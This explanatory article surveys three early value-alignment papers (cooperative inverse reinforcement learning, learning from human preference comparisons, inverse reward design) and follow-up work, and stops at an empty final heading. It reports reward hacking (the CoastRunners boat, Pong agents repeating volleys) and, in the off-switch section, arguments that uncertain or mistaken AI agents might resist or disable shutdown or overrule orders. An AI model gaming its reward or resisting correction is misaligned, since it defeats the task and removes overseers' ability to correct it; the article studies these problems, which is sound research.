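# Three early value-alignment papers at NIPS: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, learning from human preferences and inverse reward design

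## What problem did the three papers address?

Value alignment is the problem of making an artificial agent's behaviour serve the objectives of the people it works for. Nobody knows how to write those objectives down exactly, and an agent that pursues an inexact version can score very well while doing something those people hate. Three papers addressed this problem at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, abbreviated NeurIPS since 2018), a leading machine learning conference. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a formal definition of the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) each proposed a method for addressing it.

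### How an agent gets its task

All three papers concern reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. For a wheeled robot crossing a garden, the states are the places it can be, and the actions are its possible moves, such as one cell north, south, east or west. A wheel may slip and leave the robot where it was, so transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. A reward function gives a number to each state (in some versions, to each state and action together), and a horizon sets the number of steps in the task. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the optimal policy has the highest expected sum of rewards.

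In the inverse reward design paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write a Markov decision process (MDP) as M = ⟨S, A, T, r, H⟩. The states S, actions A, transition probabilities T and horizon H describe the robot and its surroundings. Only the reward function r contains information about what the designer wants, and the theory of MDPs doesn't explain where r should come from.

This gap is easy to miss in games because they come with a score. Google DeepMind's neural network DQN learned to play Atari games from the screen image and the goal of raising the score, as Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) described in introducing an interview with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, which have no score. Somebody would have to define success in terms of what the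 robot's sensors report, such as which camera pixels indicate a good scrambled egg.

So the designer writes a simpler reward, called the proxy reward, that roughly tracks the goal. The true reward is what the designer actually wants, which may exist only in the designer's head.

### How proxy rewards fail

The standard names for the failures come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), which lists five research problems. Two of the five arise because the designer wrote the wrong objective. A "negative side effect" happens when the reward function covers one task and leaves out the rest of the environment, which amounts to treating the rest as unimportant. "Reward hacking" happens when an easy solution maximises the reward function as written but defeats its purpose.

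In the side-effect example in *Inverse Reward Design*, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so her reward function covers only those, but the robot then encounters lava. As an invented illustration, suppose the function gives −1 for each cell of dirt, −2 for each cell of grass, and 0 for lava because it has no entry. A detour over 12 cells of dirt totals −12. The direct route, with 5 cells of dirt and 3 of lava, totals −5, so the robot drives into the lava. If Alice's true reward for lava is −100 a cell, the direct route is worth −305.

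Testing in a garden without lava would not have caught the mistake, because every route there has the same total under Alice's proxy as under her true reward, so a robot would behave identically with either. The problem is a little worse in "Inverse Reward Design" than in the arithmetic above, because the paper's robot recognises terrain with a trained classifier. When the robot encounters lava, the classifier produces a meaningless label, which makes the reward arbitrary.

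Alice could add a penalty for lava once she thought of it, but it may not be feasible for a designer to list in advance everything that needs a penalty. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The designer can penalise breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out electrical sockets or damage walls.

The reward-hacking example really happened, as Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), six months after *Concrete Problems*. OpenAI was training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the team assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to meet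 them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The lava reward left something out, while the boat's reward counted something that the agent could collect without racing. In both cases the optimiser worked properly, and a better one would have made things worse. Clark and Amodei called the boat's behaviour amusing, and a burning boat in a video game is harmless. But they argued that engineers routinely fall back on proxies that are easy to measure, and will keep doing so in settings where the results are more serious.

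*Concrete Problems* deliberately made this case without superintelligent machines. Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios were unnecessary and tended to produce imprecise speculation. They listed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a possible remedy for side effects, but added that practical systems of that kind were still a long way off. They also suggested leaving an agent uncertain about its reward function, an idea central to *Inverse Reward Design* a year later.

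### Inferring rewards from behaviour

If people can't write the reward function, a machine may be able to infer it from their behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the task is to find the reward function that someone's observed behaviour maximises. Russell explained it to Quanta Magazine with the example of a domestic robot that watches its owner get out of bed, grind coffee beans, prepare a drink with steam and milk, and then look happy. The robot should conclude that coffee is part of what the owner values in the morning.

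Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a robot whose owner wants coffee should not start wanting coffee itself. If it copied the owner's reward function, it would compete with the owner for coffee. The problem should therefore be defined so that the robot's objective is to maximize the owner's reward, which it learns more about by watching the owner.

Behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function, though, because many fit the same actions. A person who walks into the kitchen every morning may want the coffee, the radio or the warm stove. An algorithm can handle this uncertainty by assigning a probability to each candidate. The probabilities before it sees any evidence are called the prior, and the updated probabilities are called the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the observed behaviour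 if that candidate were true, then rescaling the results so that they sum to 1.

Applying the rule requires the probability that a person with a given reward function takes a given action. Assuming perfect behaviour gives silly answers, because people make mistakes and run into limits. According to the project summary for one of Russell's research grants, printed by Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, humanity's failure so far to cure cancer is no evidence that people don't care about it.

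The usual repair is the noisy choice model, which assumes that people choose better options more often without always choosing the best. The probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(option i) = exp(β × vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × vⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the value of option i, the sum runs over all the options, and β (beta) measures how reliable the person is. If two options are worth 1 and 0 and β = 1, the person chooses the better one with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73. Multiplying both values by 5, or setting β to 5, raises the probability to e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), about 0.99. At β = 0, the person chooses each option with probability 0.5. Only the difference between the values matters, so options worth 101 and 100 also give 0.73 when β = 1.

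Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that its owner values coffee at 1 and tea at 0, or the other way round. The owner then picks coffee. With β = 1, the probability that the owner prefers coffee rises to 0.73, and after three mornings of coffee it is e³/(e³ + 1), or about 0.95. With β = 5, it reaches 0.99 after a single morning, so a robot that sets β too high, overrating its owner's reliability, becomes nearly certain much too fast.

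The formula is much older than the three papers. Christiano and colleagues trace their version to the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, a method for estimating scores from paired comparisons, and liken it to chess's Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The IRL work that the 2016 paper builds on uses the formula to model how a "noisily expert" demonstrator chooses actions or whole courses of action. Christiano's group applies it to a person picking the better of two clips, and *Inverse Reward Design* applies it to a designer picking a reward function to write down.

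The noisy choice model is a convenient assumption more than a tested theory of people. In the model, the probability of error falls towards zero as the gap in value between the options grows. Real raters sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer, and Christiano and colleagues adjusted their model for that. Systematic error is harder to handle because the model assumes that people are always more likely to choose the better option. If someone reliably takes a biscuit and regrets it afterwards, a robot using the model will conclude that they value biscuits.

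### What "value alignment" meant in 2016

The worry goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener advised checking beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what people truly want, not just a "colorful imitation" of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open their paper with a shortened version of that sentence. They leave out Wiener's reason for urgency, which was that a machine may act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to step in before it finishes.

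Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, made the idea part of Berkeley's research programme. He told Quanta Magazine in 2015 that the most convincing argument for concern about advanced AI "has to do with value alignment", meaning that people build a system that is extremely good at optimising an objective that isn't quite right. In his project "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research, he promised a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of IRL, which the 2016 paper provided. In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with value alignment as its research focus. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, reported that the center launched with a grant of $5,555,550 from the Open Philanthropy Project.

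It is unclear whether Russell also coined the name. One participant in the forum discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined* recalls him suggesting "alignment" in 2014 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another research non-profit. Another participant asked Russell in person, and he denied having coined the name.

The Berkeley group used "value alignment" in a narrower sense than the term suggests. "Values" meant a reward function, which in the formal model belonged to one person. When asked about conflicts between people's values, Russell called them "an intrinsic problem". His only suggestion was that machines might err on the side of doing nothing, which he admitted could be difficult.

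The group also assumed that an agent will pursue whatever objective its designers specify. Economists study a similar situation, the principal-agent problem, in which an employer sets incentives for an employee who has their own desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that an artificial agent has no desires of its own, so misalignment comes entirely from the gap between what the human and the robot know about the reward. If people could state the correct reward function, they could program it in. *Concrete Problems* did not share this strong assumption. Two of its five problems, unsafe exploration and unfamiliar inputs, can cause harm even when the objective is right. But the assumption makes alignment tractable by reducing it to inference, leaving designers to decide what the agent should treat as evidence.

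### The conference and the papers

*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) describes NIPS as a top-tier annual machine learning conference, with 8,000 attendees in 2016. Researchers in the field publish much of their best work at conferences, so acceptance at NIPS carries similar weight to publication in a leading journal in other sciences. In 2016 the programme chairs accepted 568 of 2,406 submissions, after about six reviews of each (von Luxburg, Guyon and colleagues, *The review process for NIPS 2016*, 2016). The following year, they accepted 679 of 3,240 (NIPS, *Opening remarks*, 2017).

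*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is a June 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, all then at the University of California, Berkeley. In its model, a robot learns by interacting with a person who knows the reward and has a strong incentive to teach the robot.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* followed in June 2017 as a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had both worked on *Concrete Problems*, were at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. The other author was Tom Brown. The paper's agents learn from people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long.

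The Berkeley group released another paper, *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli, Abbeel, Russell and Dragan, in November 2017. In it, the robot treats a reward function that has already been written as evidence of what its designer wants, and interprets it in light of the setting the designer had in mind.

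## How do CIRL and inverse reward design infer what people want?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and inverse reward design (IRD) both leave the robot with a posterior over many possible rewards, and most of the later argument is about what the robot should do with it.

### A game in which one player knows the reward

A CIRL game has two players, a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Here s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and robot's actions, and θ is a parameter that represents what the human wants. The human learns θ at the start, while the robot has only a prior over it.

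Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human loses out whenever the robot guesses θ wrongly. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the reward includes no bonus for either. Standard IRL can't model this teaching because it assumes that the person acts as if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the task. A better lesson would include where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

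"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

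Suppose θ = 0.49, so that the human slightly prefers staples. An expert acting alone would make two staples. The robot would conclude that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of that range, and make 90 staples. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
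| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. Making only staples gives a total of 92(1 − θ), and the mixed choice always gives 51. These are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446, so the human should switch from staples to the mixed choice there. By symmetry, the mixed choice stops being the best option above θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. An expert acting in isolation would make one of each only at θ = 0.5.

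A robot that knew θ would make 50 of each when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9 (0.444 and 0.556), so one choice among three conveys almost everything the robot could use. The example also shows that demonstrating a task expertly is not always the best way to teach a robot that expects expert demonstrations. Designers who assume expert demonstrations should therefore expect experienced users to break that assumption.

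### What the reduction leaves unsolved

General algorithms for finding the best pair of policies for two agents with private information take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human sees once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any CIRL game can be converted into a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a problem in which a single agent cannot see the whole state. This POMDP has |S|·|Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and possible θ. As a result, the robot needs only the current state and its posterior over θ, not the full history of the game.

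The single agent in the proof is an imaginary coordinator. At every step, it chooses an action for the robot and a rule that assigns the human an action for each possible value of θ. There are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| such rules, where |Aᴴ| is the number of human actions and |Θ| is the number of possible values of θ. With three actions and ten values of θ, there are 59,049 rules to choose from.

The coordinator approach also assumes that somebody can program both players, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality". Real people and robots would have to develop compatible policies separately. If several pairs of policies are equally good, the person may choose a policy from one pair and the robot a policy from another.

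The experiment therefore tested something more modest: whether teaching beats expert demonstration when the robot runs ordinary IRL. A simulated human steered around a grid while the robot watched, and then the robot started from a random cell and steered itself. The reward at each cell was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each one a measure of closeness to some point on the map, and the robot had to infer the weights. The expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there. The instructive one chose a path by maximising

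(reward along the path) − η × (distance between the path's features and the target features)²

The target features are those the robot would expect to observe from someone with the true θ. η sets how much reward the demonstrator gives up to make the demonstration clearer. In the paper's illustration, this path visits both rewarding areas, so the robot learns about both.

Over 500 randomly drawn rewards, instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, including regret, which is the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true reward. A follow-up varied how reliable the robot assumed the human to be, and regret was lowest when the assumed reliability was intermediate. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many rewards that share a best path. All the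 demonstrators were programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether people teach this way.

### Reading a reward function as evidence

IRD starts later, when a designer has already written a proxy reward and tested it somewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour, by the true reward, in the world they had in mind:

P(proxy | true) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in the training world)

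This is the noisy choice model again, and the expectation is over what a robot would do in the training world if it followed the proxy. Bayes' rule turns the formula round:

P(true | proxy) ∝ P(true) × exp(β × expected true reward in the training world) / Z(true)

Z(true) adds up the same exponential for every proxy the designer could have written instead.

For example, Alice's proxy gives −1 for each cell of dirt, −2 for grass and 0 for lava. In an invented illustration, the training garden has two routes, one over ten cells of dirt and the other over six of grass. Alice chooses between this proxy, which sends the robot over the dirt, and another that sends it over the grass. If this proxy matches what she wants, the dirt route is worth −10 and the grass route −12, and with β = 1 she writes this proxy with probability 0.88. If she actually prefers grass, at −1 against −2 for dirt, the routes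 are worth −20 and −6, and the probability falls below one in a million, so her proxy is strong evidence against that preference.

It is no evidence about lava. Suppose three candidates for her true reward agree on dirt and grass but give lava +5, 0 or −10 a cell. Neither training route crosses lava, so the probability is 0.88 under all three candidates. If each candidate started with a probability of one third, each still has that probability.

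Suppose the robot is now in the earlier garden, where it can take a detour over 12 cells of dirt or a shortcut over 5 of dirt and 3 of lava. The detour is worth −12 under every candidate. The shortcut is worth +10, −5 or −35, an average of −10, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives into the lava. A robot that judges each route by its worst candidate compares −35 with −12 and takes the detour. Averaging would also have been safe if the last candidate had given lava −100, but relying on averaging makes safety depend on how much weight the prior happens to put on disasters.

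A robot that plans for the worst case needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every route's features can change which route has the best worst case, though it never changes which has the best average. In preliminary tests, the average feature values from the training world worked best as the reference point. Taking the worst case separately at each step also worked better than taking it once for the whole route.

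Z(true) is the hardest part to compute, because each alternative proxy requires solving a planning problem. The paper offers two shortcuts. One is to sample a limited set of proxies. In the other, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, then runs IRL as if a person had demonstrated that behaviour β times. A higher β means that the robot assumes a more skilled designer and so counts more imaginary demonstrations.

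### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a grid world called Lavaland, where training maps had no lava. In the easy versions, the robot had a feature that indicated each terrain type. One of these tested side effects, much as in Alice's garden. Another imitated reward hacking with two sensors whose readings matched throughout training but differed on lava, which one classified as the target and the other as grass. A robot that follows the proxy literally may head for the lava. The IRD robot had no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so it went to a target that both identified.

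The harder versions replaced the terrain labels with 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The simulated designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but did not account for lava. The designer could either fit a linear reward to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains, or train a classifier on those terrains and assign rewards to its output.

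The experiments measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. It did so less often when planning with IRD than when following the proxy reward literally, and the pattern with raw observations was much the same as in the easy versions. Classifier features were much harder for every method, partly because when a map has several lava cells, there is a fair chance that the classifier labels at least one of them as the target. Sorting the cells into categories first also made it harder for IRD to recover how uncertain it should be.

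I would put more weight on that weaker result than on the successes, since the paper opens with the case of a robot with a learned perception system. The designer's errors were also simulated and simple. Hadfield-Menell's group proposed studies with real designers, whose mistakes may be systematic. And IRD can't find the true reward if it isn't among the candidates. For example, if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum of them would match what Alice wants.

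### Will the robot let people switch it off?

The Berkeley group argued that this uncertainty can make a robot safer. In the off-switch game, a 2017 follow-up to CIRL, a robot that is unsure of its objective lets a human switch it off, because the human's attempt is evidence that carrying on would be bad. AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the programmers make a mistake. In his game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and computes the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. It therefore chooses the risky action whatever θ is, and instructions can't change that because they only give it information about θ. When θ = 1, it takes an action worth −50 that it values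 at 54. This happens 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the average payoff, while the highest possible payoff is 2. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to follow it.

Hard-coding obedience to the instruction restores a positive expected reward of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid situations where people can give the instruction, if it can. The Berkeley theorems don't cover these cases because they assume the robot has the correct posterior. Carey notes that a shutdown button exists for when other assurances have failed.

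Another objection, made in *updated deference*, applies even to code without bugs. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes *updated deference* as a response to Russell's group by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. An uncertain AI may prefer shutdown to acting on a bad guess, but it would often do better to keep watching people, learn what it can about its objective, and then pursue that objective itself. Once it has learned everything available, it has no further reason to defer, and if it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

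A robot that has correctly learned what people want arguably ought to overrule a mistaken order. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a disagreement over whether ignoring shutdown commands in such cases is a feature, as Smitha Milli and colleagues argued, or a bug, as Carey did. *updated deference* accepts that if a prior reliably led to the right values, people could let the AI improve itself without slowing it down. The case for overruling orders therefore depends on writing such a prior, which nobody has done. With a wrong prior, the robot becomes confident in the wrong objective and treats attempts to correct it as interference.

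Later theorems mostly specify when a robot will defer to a human. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent obeys shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the human never requests shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows what the human has observed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is only boundedly rational, a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the off-switch paper had already noted a related gap, in which a robot with another source of the same information may disable the switch, learn, and only then decide. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead obtains corrigibility in an adapted off-switch game from a small set of utilities chosen for that purpose.

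### From recipes to Minecraft

The rulebook problem was solved first. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) noticed that the planner doesn't need to consider every rulebook. The human knows θ, so once the planner has fixed how the robot will respond to each human action, it can calculate the human's best action directly. It then has to search only the robot's actions. The same change lets the planner model the human as noisy instead of perfectly rational.

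Malik and colleagues tested their method on a kitchen task in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the human wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory. In the solutions, the human also subtly teaches the robot. A human who wants soup adds tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, because any ingredient might confuse the robot. CIRL pairs made the right dish every time, while IRL pairs failed in up to half the games. Malik and colleagues also found some signs of such teaching in real people, in a pilot study they called very preliminary.

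Researchers now usually call CIRL games assistance games. The largest jump in scale came from *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), whose assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing, because early in training most of its guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts the plan and the player's next moves, and a search procedure adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero uses those predictions to choose actions.

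With a simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only about four actions. Real participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke one or two blocks that AssistanceZero had misplaced, it often removed the other wrong blocks.

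This success came from solving only the assistant's half of the 2016 game. Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human, built from 18 recorded episodes plus planning, and trained the assistant to respond to it, without calculating how the human should teach. They also propose, but have not tested, an assistance game for chatbots. Messages are the actions, the user's task is the hidden θ, and a second language model that knows the task assigns the reward, so an assistant that merely fooled the user would earn little.

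Solving for the human's and the robot's policies together remains hard. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that full planning is still too slow to run during an interaction, and gives exact solutions for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let a human and an assistant, over repeated interactions, approach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward of the best joint policy. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal.

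### What became of inverse reward design

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar good things. "Inverse Reward Design" gave the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggested that the robot should ask its designer about anything the proxy reward left unspecified.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends IRD by asking the designer questions. In the paper's example, Alice wants a program to buy flights, and she tunes its reward function until it picks the right flight in training, a nonstop daytime one for $7. She never penalises overnight flights because the program never chose one, so plain IRD can't work out how much she minds them. The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight, and learns from her answer. It asks the question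 it expects to be most informative. In simulations with up to a million candidate reward functions, it substantially outperformed plain IRD on new test problems, though a program answered the questions instead of a person.

More recent work keeps IRD's premise but changes the method. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also assume that a designer imagines a range of ordinary behaviour and writes a reward that suits it. They define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under that behaviour. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do, but optimising it hard breaks the correlation. They penalise the agent for straying from the states and actions that the ordinary behaviour would produce, rather than inferring the true reward as IRD does. This improved the true reward in simulations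 of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in training a language model, all more complex than Lavaland. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a set of plausible proxies, an approach similar to IRD's worst-case planning.

Asking the designer questions may matter more as agents become more capable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, specifying a safe fixed objective for a sufficiently capable agent takes an impractical amount of information. One of the remedies they suggest is an agent that keeps learning what its designer wants while it works, and asks when it is uncertain.

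## How did agents learn tasks from human comparisons of short clips?

The two Berkeley methods need a person who can demonstrate the task or write a rough reward function for it. Neither is easy when the task is a backflip by a one-legged robot, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Christiano and colleagues based their 2017 method on such comparisons. They noted that it fits the CIRL framework as a game in which the human can only state preferences. But their agent treats each answer as a noisy report of which clip earned more reward, rather than treating the human as a teacher with a strategy.

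### The training loop

The agent's policy is a neural network that starts out acting more or less at random in a simulator. The software cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or presses "can't tell", which discards the pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from these answers to score each moment of behaviour. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximise its total score. The next clips come from the updated policy.

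The policy keeps practising while people label clips and the reward model updates, so the agent's reward function changes as it learns. Labelling is heaviest at the start. In the Atari experiments, 500 comparisons came from random play, and the rate of new questions had halved after about five million frames of training.

The labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and took three to five seconds per comparison. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to "select the one in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, since the two clips usually began from different positions. For the standard tasks, the instructions also defined "better". With the one-legged Hopper robot, contractors were to judge movement to the right first and use height to break ties. So on those tasks they were mostly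 applying a reward function already written out in words.

### From answers to a reward

The reward model relies on the noisy choice model with β = 1. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip, then

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the sums are 2 and 1, the one-point gap again gives 0.73. Christiano's group also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the probability to 0.71 (0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5).

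Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer that the person chose:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred)]

The sum runs over all the labelled pairs. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and for a tie both are ½. In the example, choosing clip 1 adds 0.35 to the loss and choosing clip 2 adds 1.23, so an answer to which the reward model gave a low probability has a larger effect on its training. The allowance for random answers matters most when the right choice is obvious. If the two clips' predicted reward sums differ by 10 and the person hits the wrong key, the plain formula adds 10 to the loss, while the adjusted one adds about 3.

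The method trains three reward models, each on its own random sample of the answers, and averages their rescaled outputs. To choose which pairs of clips to show the person, the software draws ten times as many as it needs, has each model predict the person's answer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions differ most. If the models estimate the chance that the person prefers clip 1 at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair is a better candidate than one where all three estimates are 0.5, even though the averages are equal. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation to asking the most informative question, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

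### What the agents learned

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure the results. To hide it, they blacked out the score on the Atari screen and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro. They also stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because an early ending would have given the agent information about the task.

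On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels came close to matching agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The researchers also tried synthetic labels from a program that always picked the clip with more true reward. On most tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient. They did clearly better on the four-legged Ant, apparently because people were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents slightly outperformed those trained on the true reward, possibly because the reward model had learned to reward the steps that usually lead to success as well as success itself.

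The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels each. With synthetic labels, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never matched it on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human labels usually worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anything, so it rarely scores, but the labellers rewarded any progress towards passing a car.

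Each human-feedback curve shows a single run, whereas the others average five runs in robotics and three on Atari. An author also supplied the labels for two of the robotics tasks because time was short. The broad result, that a few hours of labelling can replace a reward function on many tasks, doesn't depend on any one curve. The comparisons between human and synthetic labels on particular games deserve much less confidence, because each relies on a single human-feedback run.

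The backflip was the real test of the idea because it had no ready-made reward function. The Hopper robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and the evidence that the agents succeeded is video footage.

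Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36, and a day of computing for an Atari run cost about $25. Because these costs were so close, Christiano's group thought that cutting the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. The agent received feedback on under 1% of its interactions according to the preprint's abstract, and on about 0.1% according to the abstract on the conference website. For Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or 0.55%.

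### Endless volleys

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. In the most revealing test, they collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Early clips show how a beginner plays, so a reward model fitted to them may well be wrong about the situations that a better player reaches. The policy then optimises the part that the model has learned, which is reward hacking of a learned reward. When people keep labelling new clips, they see the volleys and can mark them down. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

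Other tests supported using clips and comparisons. Agents trained on comparisons of single frames needed many more labels to reach the same performance. In robotics, learning from comparisons worked much better than fitting the reward model to the exact total reward of each clip, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where the researchers had limited the rewards to a narrow range, neither approach consistently won.

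### What was new

Machine learning researchers had been training agents from human preferences for years, and Wirth and Fürnkranz surveyed the field in 2013. Akrour and colleagues used the same basic approach in 2012, but with whole courses of action, hand-coded features and robots with four degrees of freedom. Wilson and colleagues asked about pairs of short clips in the same year, but a program supplied the answers, and they assumed that the reward measured closeness to an unknown target policy.

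The 2017 paper could therefore be criticized as incremental, but it worked at a larger scale. Its robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, its Atari agents worked from raw images, and the feedback came from real people. It used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but less than ten times as much human time, because each comparison took only seconds.

### From clips to chatbots

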